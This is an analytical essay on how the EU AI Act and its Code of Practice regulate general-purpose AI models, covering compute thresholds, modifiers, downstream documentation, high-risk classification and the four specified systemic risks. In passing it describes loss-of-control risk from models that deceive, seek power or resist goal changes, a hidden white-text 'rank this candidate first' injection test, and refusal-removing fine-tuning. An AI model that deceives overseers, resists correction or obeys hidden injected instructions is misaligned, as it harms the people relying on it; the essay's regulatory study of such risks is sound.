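- its reach in the EU market, presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
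- the number of registered end-users

Having 10,000 business users satisfies only one of the seven criteria for designating a model as carrying systemic risk, and the Commission must still make the decision. Under the broader wording of the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, a model should count as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to its reach. But in the articles, reach matters only through designation, so the developer of a widely used model without high-impact capabilities can wait for the Commission to act.

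A designated provider's duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. If the provider should have notified the Commission about the model, the duties date back to when the model qualified, and the provider risks a fine. A provider designated under Annex XIII can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

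### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. The Act does not say when such a company becomes the provider of a new model, and the European Commission considers that it does so only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is again compute: the modification must take more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. (The rule applies to other companies. The Commission generally treats the original provider's own updates as part of the same model.)

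A modifier often does not know how much compute was used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot reasonably estimate the amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

| Original model | Modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|
| The 400-billion-parameter model, with its 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP known | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Systemic-risk model, compute unknown | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
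| Other general-purpose model, compute unknown | about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

Suppose the job-screening vendor fine-tunes the 400-billion-parameter model on 100,000 past applications of 2,000 tokens each. That takes about 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/25,000 of the first figure in the table, so the vendor does not become the provider of a model. If the vendor fine-tunes through the developer's API, the developer may count as the modifier because it controls the model's weights (its learned parameters).

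Because of the fallback, a company that uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the same model is above the threshold if it doesn't know the original compute figure, even though it would be well below the threshold if it did. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask developers for their compute figures.

A company that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model using more than a third of the original training compute has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the law presumes that the modified one is too, so the company must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties. A modified model can also pass the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP when the original did not. For example, if a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company modifies it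 with 3 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the second company has used more than a third of the original compute.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because adding the same amount of data to a larger model takes more compute. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion. The greater weakness is that compute is a poor measure of what a modification does. Fine-tuning that removes a model's trained refusals can take very little compute, yet it may change the risk more than training on trillions of tokens of additional text. In the guidelines, the Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications, which implies that the original provider should anticipate the effects of smaller ones.

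### Dangerous models that are not general

ESM3, a family of protein-design models from EvolutionaryScale, shows what can go wrong when the test for generality comes first. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence or structure, or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research, while the larger ones are available only through an API with safety filters.

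*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into seven steps and argues that ESM3 could make four easier, including the design and weaponisation of an agent. The paper bases this assessment on the model's documentation rather than experiments, and cites other researchers who doubt that such tools add much to the real-world risk.

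ESM3 generates proteins, not human language, images or video, so it does not meet the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models. The Act itself is less clear, because ESM3 has more than the billion parameters mentioned in Recital 98 and can generate sequences, predict structures and identify functions, which are arguably distinct tasks. Annex XIII includes biological sequences in one of its criteria for systemic risk, but the Commission can apply the annex only to general-purpose models, so that criterion may not apply to specialised biological models like ESM3. The high-risk rules do not cover ESM3 either. Its purpose is much clearer than a chatbot's, but protein design is not on the Annex III list.

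The study also misstates the training compute of the smallest version as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would put it well above the threshold for generality. Its 1.4 billion parameters and the reported 771 billion tokens give about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The smallest version, the downloadable model that worries Qureshi and colleagues most, therefore used about one-fifteenth of the threshold compute and would not meet the criterion even without the language requirement.

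They would prefer the Commission to interpret generality more broadly, designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines. This would be quick, but it would stretch the definition. If several protein tasks make a model general, a weather model that forecasts wind, rain and waves could arguably count as general too, and its developer would face documentation duties for no obvious safety reason. They also suggest amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general, which would take much longer but would deal with the actual problem.

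### Too many models above the line

The fixed threshold may also cover more models than the legislators had in mind. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter raised this in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025. They had written it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one provider can release many models. Still, hundreds of models would probably include some from smaller companies that the chapter was not designed for.

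The chairs urged the Commission to update the threshold, create a fast way to contest the presumption, explore criteria based on capabilities, and state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. The Act's text supports them, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. There is also a practical argument for their position, since strict duties for a weaker model may prevent little harm if better models are widely available.

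But a model that can help someone culture a pathogen can still do so after a better model appears. If the better model has strong safeguards and the older one has none, an attacker may well choose the older one. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would remove the presumption for the 400-billion-parameter model without changing its capabilities.

### Compute as a measure of capability

Recital 111 calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" of capability, and the guidelines call it an "imperfect proxy". As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models.

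Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, makes the problem worse. Suppose another company uses the 400-billion-parameter model to generate 2 trillion tokens of private training data, then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on these and 18 trillion other tokens. The training takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating the data takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which adds 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is only about half the threshold because the European Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model, although the smaller one may gain much of its ability. If the company instead generates 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best 2 trillion, the total rises to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the law presumes that the smaller model has high-impact capabilities, even though its size and the amount of text it is trained on are unchanged.

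The 10²⁵ presumption, which is based on training compute, also doesn't account for the computing resources a model uses after release. Many models solve harder problems when they have more computing time to work on an answer, without further training. The Code tells providers to consider these resources when they assess risks.

Benchmarks would measure ability more directly than compute does, and the Act allows the Commission to add them. However, final results are available only after training, and a provider that wants to stay out of the systemic-risk tier has little reason to get the best performance out of its model. Compute is known earlier and is much harder to understate by accident. It is therefore a reasonably good signal that a provider should contact the Commission, but a much worse main basis for deciding which models are dangerous. Rebuttal and designation can correct its errors,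 but only one model at a time.

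## What providers must tell those who build on the model

Most general-purpose models stay below the systemic-risk threshold, and their developers mainly have to write things down. Under *Article 53*, on the European Commission's site, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
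- give information to downstream providers that intend to build the model into their systems
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office

EU copyright law lets rightholders opt out of text and data mining of their works, and the developer's policy must explain how the developer will find and respect those opt-outs. The public summary gives rightholders some idea of what content was used to train the model.

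### The open-source exemption

A developer that releases its model as open source is exempt from the two documentation duties. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information on the architecture and how to use the model. Developers outside the EU that meet these conditions also do not need a representative in the EU, according to *EU AI Act*, a table of the obligations by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

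The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. This makes sense, because nobody can tell from a model's weights which books its developer trained it on.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, justifies the open-source exemption on the grounds that developers can no longer control what happens to a model once anyone can download it. That is a good reason not to hold developers responsible for later uses, but a weaker reason to excuse them from describing the model, which they can do better than anyone else on the day of release. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, whose developers must provide full documentation even if the licence is open.

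### Intended tasks in the documentation

The first item that *Annex XI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires in a general-purpose model's technical documentation is "the tasks that the model is intended to perform" and the kinds of AI system it can go into. *Annex IV*, on the European Commission's site, also puts the intended purpose first in the technical file for a high-risk system. The job-screening vendor's duties follow from its stated purpose, but the model developer's list of tasks has no such effect. A developer that lists only translation and drafting still has a general-purpose model if the model can do much more. If the model carries systemic risk, the developer must still assess how it could help a hacker.

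Little depends on how a provider fills in the "intended uses" entry, as the form in the Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) shows. A signatory can describe either the uses it intends or the uses it prohibits, in a recommended 200 words, or enter "N/A" if neither fits the model's licence. One suggested entry is a "variety of natural language tasks". That description would be too vague for a high-risk system, because the vendor could not work out from it what to test.

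The use acquires legal weight only when a downstream provider chooses one for its own product.

### What the job-screening vendor receives

*Annex XII*, on the European Commission's site, lists the minimum information that downstream providers must receive. It includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, licence, release date, architecture and number of parameters. It also covers the formats and maximum sizes of inputs and outputs, the tools needed to connect the model, and the type, origin and curation of the training data. On the Code's form, downstream providers see only a range for the number of parameters, such as 100 to 500 billion, and the exact number goes to the AI Office.

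Most of this information helps an engineer connect the model to a product, but almost none of it shows how well the model reads a CV. Annex XII does not list evaluation results, and Annex XI explicitly requires them only for systemic-risk models, in documentation meant for the authorities. Teichmann compares the package to a model card and argues that a standard format ensures companies get the information they need to manage risk. But Annex XII does not require the information on performance across subgroups and known failure modes that Teichmann says a model card includes.

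*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for CERRE, goes through the high-risk requirements and proposes what suppliers might share for each. Comparing these proposals with Annex XII shows what information the vendor still lacks.

| Vendor's duty | What Annex XII provides | What the vendor may still need |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Intended tasks, acceptable use policy | Risks the developer found, and what it did about them |
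| Data governance (Article 10) | Type, origin and curation of data | Make-up of the datasets, known gaps, results of bias checks |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | No performance figures | Test results, known triggers of errors, vulnerabilities |
| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Nothing | Records held on the developer's servers |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Release date | Notice of updates and newly found faults |

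The vendor can fill part of the third column by testing its finished product. It could submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's, move every date back by fifteen years, or hide the instruction "rank this candidate first" in white text. It would need these tests even if the developer's documentation were perfect, because the ranking also depends on the vendor's prompt and the retailer's job profile.

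Testing can show that the product marks down career breaks, but not whether the training data is the cause. The vendor also cannot learn from testing that the developer will change the model next month, and a vendor that uses the model through an API typically has no access to the developer's logs.

### Getting more than the minimum

Annex XII lists only the minimum information that model providers must give downstream providers. Article 53 also requires this information to give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and to enable them to comply with the Act. A downstream provider can therefore argue that it needs evaluation results, even though the annex omits them. Model providers that signed the Transparency chapter of the Code of Practice have promised to answer requests for necessary information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. They can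 still protect trade secrets, which will often be their reason for refusing a request.

*Article 25*, on the European Commission's site, gives providers of high-risk systems a stronger claim. Under paragraph 4, the system provider and its supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Digital Omnibus added AI models to the inputs listed there. Schnurr thinks suppliers within the paragraph's scope must help, but only with requests tied to a specific obligation. On this reading, a model supplier would have to explain how its model's error rates vary if the system provider needs this for its accuracy documentation, but could refuse a general request for everything it knows about bias.

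This works best when the vendor buys directly from the developer. Many vendors instead rent a model through a cloud platform and have no contract with its developer. Schnurr would let information pass along the existing contracts, from developer to platform to vendor, and would limit the Article 25(4) duty to suppliers that deal directly with the vendor over the high-risk system. That is practical, because a company cannot sign an agreement with another it cannot identify, but the vendor would then depend on what the platform had negotiated. The vendor can still get the basic information from the developer, which owes it under Article 53 to anyone who intends to integrate the model.

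Article 25(4)'s exemption for free and open-source tools and components expressly excludes general-purpose models, so an open-source developer that owes a vendor no documentation under Article 53 may still owe it a written agreement under Article 25. It is hard to see how a vendor that simply downloaded the model would obtain one. However, a vendor that runs the model on its own servers can keep complete logs, and nobody can replace the model without its knowledge.

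A vendor that cannot get the required information from a model's developer can complain to the Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the procedure. The complaint must give reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach, and it cannot be anonymous. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a small company whose only product runs on the developer's model may hesitate to complain.

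### When the developer also sells a chatbot

A developer's own chatbot is an AI system, so it has an intended purpose. If that purpose includes ranking job applicants, the chatbot is high-risk. A chatbot is harder to classify if its provider advertises it for every kind of office work without mentioning recruitment or ruling it out.

Many lawyers would leave the responsibility with the customer. In *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, on CEE Legal Matters, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance distinguishes designing a system for a use from merely not preventing that use. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reasons that the user decides what a general-purpose system is for and may therefore become the provider of a high-risk system. Article 25 partly supports them, because its rule on customers that give a system a high-risk purpose expressly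 covers general-purpose AI systems. The legislators must therefore have expected that some of these systems would not be high-risk at first.

The Commission took a stricter view in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The chatbot would then be high-risk.

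The draft distinguishes intended use from foreseeable misuse, so whether a provider can foresee a use does not by itself determine whether that use is intended. For example, any chatbot provider can foresee that recruiters will paste in CVs. The Commission interprets this as intended use unless the provider has clearly ruled it out, in which case it is misuse.

The Commission's reading fits the definition of intended purpose, which counts advertising. A company that advertises its product for every use has little reason to object when a regulator relies on that claim. But the Commission would largely bring back, through interpretation, the Council's 2022 text, which the legislators dropped. The guidelines will not bind the courts, and the draft may change, since companies could comment until 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines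 on high-risk classification* (2026).

### What an exclusion achieves

Hardly any chatbot provider would choose to meet the high-risk requirements for every use in Annex III, so the draft gives nearly all of them a reason to exclude those uses. Some already excluded them in their licence terms before the Commission published the draft.

Under the draft, a provider cannot exclude a use through its terms of service alone if its examples or marketing promote that use. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials. In *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the law firm William Fry concludes that contractual exclusions need "coherent operational substance" to protect a provider. If that means technically blocking requests for excluded uses, it goes further than the draft's general principles, which concern how the provider presents its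 product.

If a chatbot's provider validly excludes high-risk uses, the chatbot stays out of the high-risk category, and a customer that uses it for recruitment anyway becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's provider then has no duty to help that customer, a duty the Omnibus had just spelled out in more detail in Article 25(2). On the Commission's reading, few customers of a general chatbot would receive this help, because a chatbot whose provider has not excluded high-risk uses is high-risk from the start, and Article 25(2) then does not apply to a customer that merely uses it for recruitment.

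A vendor that builds on the underlying model is entitled to the Annex XII information regardless of what the chatbot's terms exclude. Schnurr would also let suppliers opt out of the Article 25(4) agreement by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct shows that they knew of and accepted the use. This would protect a supplier such as a web-search service that does not know a recruitment tool is calling it, but the proposal is less convincing for a large model developer.

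### Harm that neither set of rules catches

Carey's criticism that the model rules and system rules don't match is easiest to test on a product outside Annex III. Suppose a company sells a text-based companion for lonely adults, built on another developer's model that is below the systemic-risk threshold. The developer documents the model but doesn't have to study what it might say to a lonely person. The company must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, but unless the product falls under one of the Act's bans, the company doesn't have to check before release how the companion answers someone who mentions suicide. The criticism is correct in this case because the Act requires neither company to look for the danger in advance.

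Building the companion on a model with systemic risk would not close the gap. A much weaker model could give the same bad answer, so the risk is not systemic.

The authorities have more power once the product is on sale. Schnurr points out that EU market surveillance rules cover all AI systems under the Act, whether or not they are high-risk. A provider with reason to believe that its system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the authorities. But a provider whose system is not high-risk does not have to monitor it, so it may have no such reason until a user is harmed. Schnurr expects serious incidents outside the listed high-risk areas too, and suggests a shared industry database like those in aviation and cybersecurity.

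The Commission can also add uses to Annex III, which it must review every year. Adding companions would close the gap for them, but not for the next unlisted product.

A use listed as high-risk can go untested. The CEE Legal Matters article describes a hypothetical case in which an employee screens CVs with Microsoft's Copilot and Microsoft's terms forbid it. Nobody has tested Copilot for recruitment, because Microsoft has excluded that use and the employer doesn't know about it. Yet the employer may have become the provider of a high-risk system, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Barry Scannell, a partner at William Fry, calls these provisions a "massive time bomb". It is unclear whether one employee's unauthorised use changes a system's purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

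## How the Code of Practice identifies the systemic risks to assess

Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, release or use. The article does not list those risks, and Recital 110 gives only examples, such as major accidents and harm to democratic processes. The job-screening vendor can look up recruitment in Annex III, but the developer of the underlying model has no equivalent list of systemic risks.

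The Act leaves the detail to codes of practice, which under Article 56 should identify the type, nature and sources of systemic risks. In a note in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office pointed out that all providers must apply the same concept of systemic risk, whether or not they sign the Code, so parts of the list of systemic risks might fit better in its own guidelines. The guidelines published in July 2025 explain which models fall under Chapter V but do not specify which risks are systemic, so the Code remains the main guide. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code a useful signal of how thorough a company must be even if it has not signed.

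Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, signatories identify systemic risks by searching among five broad types of risk and adding four specified systemic risks regardless of what the search finds.

### The open search

A signatory first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, the interests named in the Act's definition of systemic risk. Appendix 1.1 of the European Commission's final chapter adds examples that signatories must draw on, including damage to critical infrastructure, discrimination, loss of privacy, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and harm to "non-human welfare".

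The signatory must consider general research, what it knows about its own and similar models, and past incidents and near misses. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel, which lets them raise a risk that the signatory has overlooked.

Next, the signatory examines the nature of each candidate. Three characteristics are essential, and all of them come from the legal definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale along the value chain. Six others contribute to the judgement:

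- The risk grows with a model's capabilities or may emerge at their frontier.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- Its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code does not specify how many of the six contributing characteristics a risk needs or how much weight each should have. An attack with an engineered virus would have most of them. A slow loss of trust in the news might have only two or three, but a signatory could still reasonably call it systemic if it had all the essential characteristics.

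### Sources of risk in place of a use

The signatory also has to consider where each risk could come from. The maker of an ordinary product can work out most of this from how the product will be used. A model's developer does not know how the model will be used, so Appendix 1.3 lists things the developer can study without that knowledge.

Capabilities are what the model can do. The appendix lists 14, including offensive cyber skills, long-term planning, persuasion, evading human oversight and controlling physical systems. Propensities are what the model tends to do, such as making up facts, treating groups of people differently or resisting changes to its goals. Affordances are what the model's setting allows it to do, such as by giving it access to tools, computing power or infrastructure. The appendix groups these with other circumstances, such as the number of users and how easily someone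 can remove the model's safeguards.

The danger posed by a model that can find flaws in software depends largely on whether it goes along with a request to attack a hospital, has internet access, and can run as a thousand copies at once. The developer uses the answers to decide what to test, while the job-screening vendor can work this out from its product's intended purpose.

However, one of the listed sources of risk is inappropriate use, such as a customer giving the model tasks it does badly, and a developer can assess this only by imagining the tasks. The lists are also not exhaustive, so a developer that works through every entry may still miss a risk.

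### The four specified systemic risks

Appendix 1.4 contains the four risks that every signatory must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it significantly easier for malicious actors to design, acquire or release such weapons, or by increasing the damage they can do.
- Loss of control: people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This may result from misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, power-seeking, or a model creating or improving other AI on its own.
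- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities or the writing of code that exploits them.
- Harmful manipulation: a model enables the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition stresses long exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

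A signatory cannot omit a systemic risk specified in the Code on the grounds that it markets its model for other uses. A developer that sells its model for drafting emails has to assess cyber offence, just as one that sells to security firms does. It may quickly conclude that the risk is low, but only after assessing it.

For CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, the definitions focus on how much the model helps an attacker. A model that only repeats textbook chemistry does not significantly lower the barriers to an attack. Loss of control is unusual among the four risks because it can occur without a malicious user.

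### Risk scenarios

Under Measure 2.2, signatories develop scenarios for how each identified risk, including the four specified ones, might materialise. For cyber offence, a developer might imagine five criminals with basic programming skills who pay for access to its model. They split an attack on a hospital into harmless-looking requests, get the model to find a flaw in the hospital's software, and reuse the attack on 200 other hospitals that run the same software.

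With this scenario, the developer can check whether the model can find such a flaw, whether its safeguards detect a pattern across separate requests, and how far the criminals would have got without help. Like the job-screening vendor, which tests the purpose it has chosen for its product, the developer is now assessing a specific use, but a hypothetical one that it would never choose.

Later testing builds on the chosen scenarios, so a developer that considers only misuse by amateurs may never find out how much its model would help a well-funded group. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was more demanding than the final text. It required at least one scenario for each risk, with a description of the path to harm, and instructed signatories to consider foreseeable misuse, whether negligent, reckless or wilful. The final text requires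 "appropriate" scenarios and leaves their number and detail to the signatory.

### Large-scale discrimination as a candidate

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model wants to know whether discrimination in hiring is a systemic risk. The model powers the products of 200 job-screening vendors, and each vendor processes 100,000 applications a year. The model wrongly keeps one applicant in 200 off the shortlist because it is biased against the way some people write. Each vendor wrongly rejects 500 people a year, probably without noticing, and the vendors together wrongly reject 100,000.

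Discrimination is a candidate systemic risk because non-discrimination is one of the examples in Appendix 1.1. It also clearly spreads along the value chain, since every product built on a biased model can inherit the bias. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a similar case, in which bias in one leading model distorts decisions in hiring, lending and content moderation.

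The impact on the EU market looks significant with 100,000 people affected. With ten vendors, 5,000 people would be affected, and the developer would have to decide whether the impact was still significant, because the Code sets no minimum number.

The hardest part is deciding whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The developer could test this by giving the same CVs to a model a fiftieth of the size. If the small model is just as biased, the risk is not specific to advanced models, and the developer can drop it. If the large model is more biased, the answer depends on how the developer reads "specific to". A strict reading covers only risks that less advanced models do not create, while a looser one also covers risks that advanced models make materially worse. The Code lists growth with capabilities only as a contributing characteristic, which favours the strict reading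 but does not settle the question.

Bias can grow with model size. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, cites research in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) showing that larger models could be more prejudiced against African-American English even though they understood it better. The research concerns an American dialect, so a developer would still need tests in European languages.

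The contributing characteristics do not point clearly in one direction either:

| Characteristic | Discrimination in the hiring example |
|---|---|
| Grows with capabilities | Depends on the comparison with smaller models |
| Grows with reach | Yes, with each new vendor |
| Materialises fast | Partly: an update can introduce the bias overnight, but rejections add up over months |
| Triggers other risks | Possibly, if vendors train new products on old shortlists |
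| Hard to reverse | The developer can correct the model, but not a missed start to a career |
| Few actors, large harm | Yes, one developer's choices affect applicants across the EU |

Two careful developers could fill in this table differently. Under the Code, signatories should, when in doubt, interpret the appendix in good faith, considering how probable and severe the harm is. They should also extrapolate current adoption rates, so a developer with ten vendors and rapid growth should already consider the risk at 200 vendors. Both principles are reasons to include discrimination, but neither can make up for a missing essential characteristic.

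If the developer decides that the risk is systemic, it must analyse it, test for it and judge whether it is acceptable. If it decides that the risk is not systemic, it can stop there, which costs it much less but leaves each vendor to find the bias on its own. The main check is that signatories report their measures and processes to the AI Office, which can question the decision.

### From six fixed risks to four

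Independent experts chaired the drafting of the Code, and hundreds of companies, researchers and civil society groups commented. Discrimination was on the fixed list in the first two drafts.

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Others possible, such as risks to public health |
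| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, large-scale harmful manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | Signatories must consider a further list, including privacy and abuse images |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | For "potential consideration" |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four, with revised definitions | Signatories must carry out the open search |

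The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that the Code's first draft included automated AI research as a systemic risk because such research could greatly speed up AI development and make it unpredictable. The second draft moved this risk into "loss of human oversight", and it is still part of "loss of control".

The second draft also narrowed discrimination to large-scale illegal discrimination that results from a model's own propensities rather than intentional misuse. The drafters said they had chosen the five risks partly by considering whether major international frameworks recognised a risk and whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it. So in December 2024 they evidently thought that a provider could assess discrimination.

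The drafters removed it three months later, in the third draft. They wrote in that draft's notes that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the excluded risks serious but thought that other rules dealt with them better, including the Act's own rules on AI systems, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital companies. A signatory had to select a further risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

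The final version kept the four risks but made identifying others less optional. Signatories must now compile a list of candidate risks from all five types, drawing on examples that the third draft had offered for potential consideration. The final version also added an entry to the list of capabilities for those that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". It still requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

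### The dispute over fundamental rights

*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, responded to the third draft and was addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president. Signatories including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's-rights group 5Rights argued that the draft had changed the task from searching for risks to choosing them, and left the choice to the companies that would have to deal with those risks. Independent assessors could not correct that choice, because they had to examine only the risks the company had identified.

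In a joint letter of their own, representatives of Parliament and the Spanish Council presidency, which had helped negotiate the Act, rejected the view that systemic risks must result from high-impact capabilities.

The Act gives the critics some support. Its definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights, and Recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination. The Center for Democracy & Technology also points out that serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A developer may therefore have to report a kind of harm that it was not required to assess beforehand.

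The organisation also disputes the claim that other laws cover these risks. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many model developers run neither. The Digital Markets Act contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights. The high-risk rules apply only to certain systems, and Article 9 covers only risks that the system's provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The organisation argues that redesigning a product is unlikely to remove bias that comes from the model. This is slightly overstated, because a job-screening vendor can add checks or switch models. But providers of products outside Annex III, such as the companion for lonely adults, have no duties under the high-risk rules.

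The case for a short list starts from the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in Article 3(65). The chairs of the final chapter called these words the core component of the definition of systemic risk. The joint letter replies that a model can also qualify for the systemic-risk tier under Article 51 if its impact is equivalent to that of high-impact capabilities. But Article 51 determines which models fall into that tier, while Article 3(65) determines which of their risks count as systemic. The negotiators' stated intent is relevant, but a court would begin with the text they adopted.

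In practice, companies may also do more good by studying four compulsory risks properly than by covering a dozen in a paragraph each. The vendor knows the job and the applicants, so it can measure discrimination better than the developer can, but nobody further down the value chain is likely to test whether the model helps people make nerve agents. Even among developers, fewer than half of the companies in a review cited by CSET reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

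Another argument was that a shorter list would make compliance easier, because many companies already had safety policies along these lines. This argument is much weaker, because companies' existing practices are a poor guide to what the law requires. As the Center for Democracy & Technology and the other signatories of the letter objected, all but one of those policies failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse content.

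The Act's wording better supports the short list, although the drafters applied its logic somewhat unevenly. Discrimination comes mostly from a model's propensities, but so do several causes of loss of control, such as deception and power-seeking. Weaker models can also manipulate people. The difference is one of degree, because the drafters expected manipulation and loss of control, but not discrimination, to become much more dangerous as models advance. The dialect research suggests they may have been partly wrong about discrimination.

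Hacker and colleagues criticize the Act itself. They see no reason why large-scale discrimination or false information should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. They would instead consider the scale of the harm, whether it damages institutions as well as individuals, whether it is irreversible, and whether it can cascade in ways nobody can fully predict. One of their examples is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced non-consensual intimate images at scale. A much less advanced model can make such images, so under a strict reading of the Code the risk would lack the first essential characteristic regardless of how many people were harmed.

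These criteria fit the ordinary meaning of "systemic" better than the Act's definition does. But a voluntary code cannot adopt them where they conflict with Article 3(65), which only the legislators can change.

### Political choices left to companies

Carey objects to the method as well as the list. In his view, the legislators did not know what systemic risks these models posed, so they left the question open in the law for companies to resolve. Developers have most of the expertise and can therefore influence what counts as a risk. He expects them to favour risks they can measure with technical tests, and cites the third draft's treatment of fundamental rights as an example. The example only partly supports him because, although companies took part in the process, independent experts wrote the draft.

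A different objection comes from EU constitutional law. According to Hacker and colleagues, Palumbo is concerned about how much political discretion the Act delegates, and to whom. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that legislators cannot delegate choices that require wide discretion to balance conflicting interests. A bank regulator can check a capital ratio against objective criteria, but no comparable measure exists for the health of a democracy. A company that assesses "risks to democratic processes" therefore first has to decide what a healthy democracy looks like.

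A provider may have to restrict what people can do with its model to reduce a systemic risk. Suppose a provider worries about election manipulation and trains its model to refuse requests for political leaflets. This may stop a foreign influence campaign, but it also stops a volunteer who wants help with a leaflet about a bus route. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to weigh preventing the campaign against refusing the volunteer. Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* called it risky to handle election interference through a code of practice, because providers had so much discretion over whether the threshold for manipulation had been met.

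The best reply is that somebody has to make these judgements for each model, and Parliament cannot do it every time a company releases one. A list in the Act itself would also have become outdated, as Carey's own example of fishing rules illustrates. The EU regulated the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape, but scientists later questioned whether catching the large ones was wise, because it left a poorer genetic stock. Regulators can revise a code or guidelines more easily than a law.

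Companies also have limited discretion. They cannot remove any of the four specified risks, and they must consider what the AI Office tells them and interpret the Code in line with the Office's guidance. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on how far its limits on delegation apply to this kind of risk regulation.

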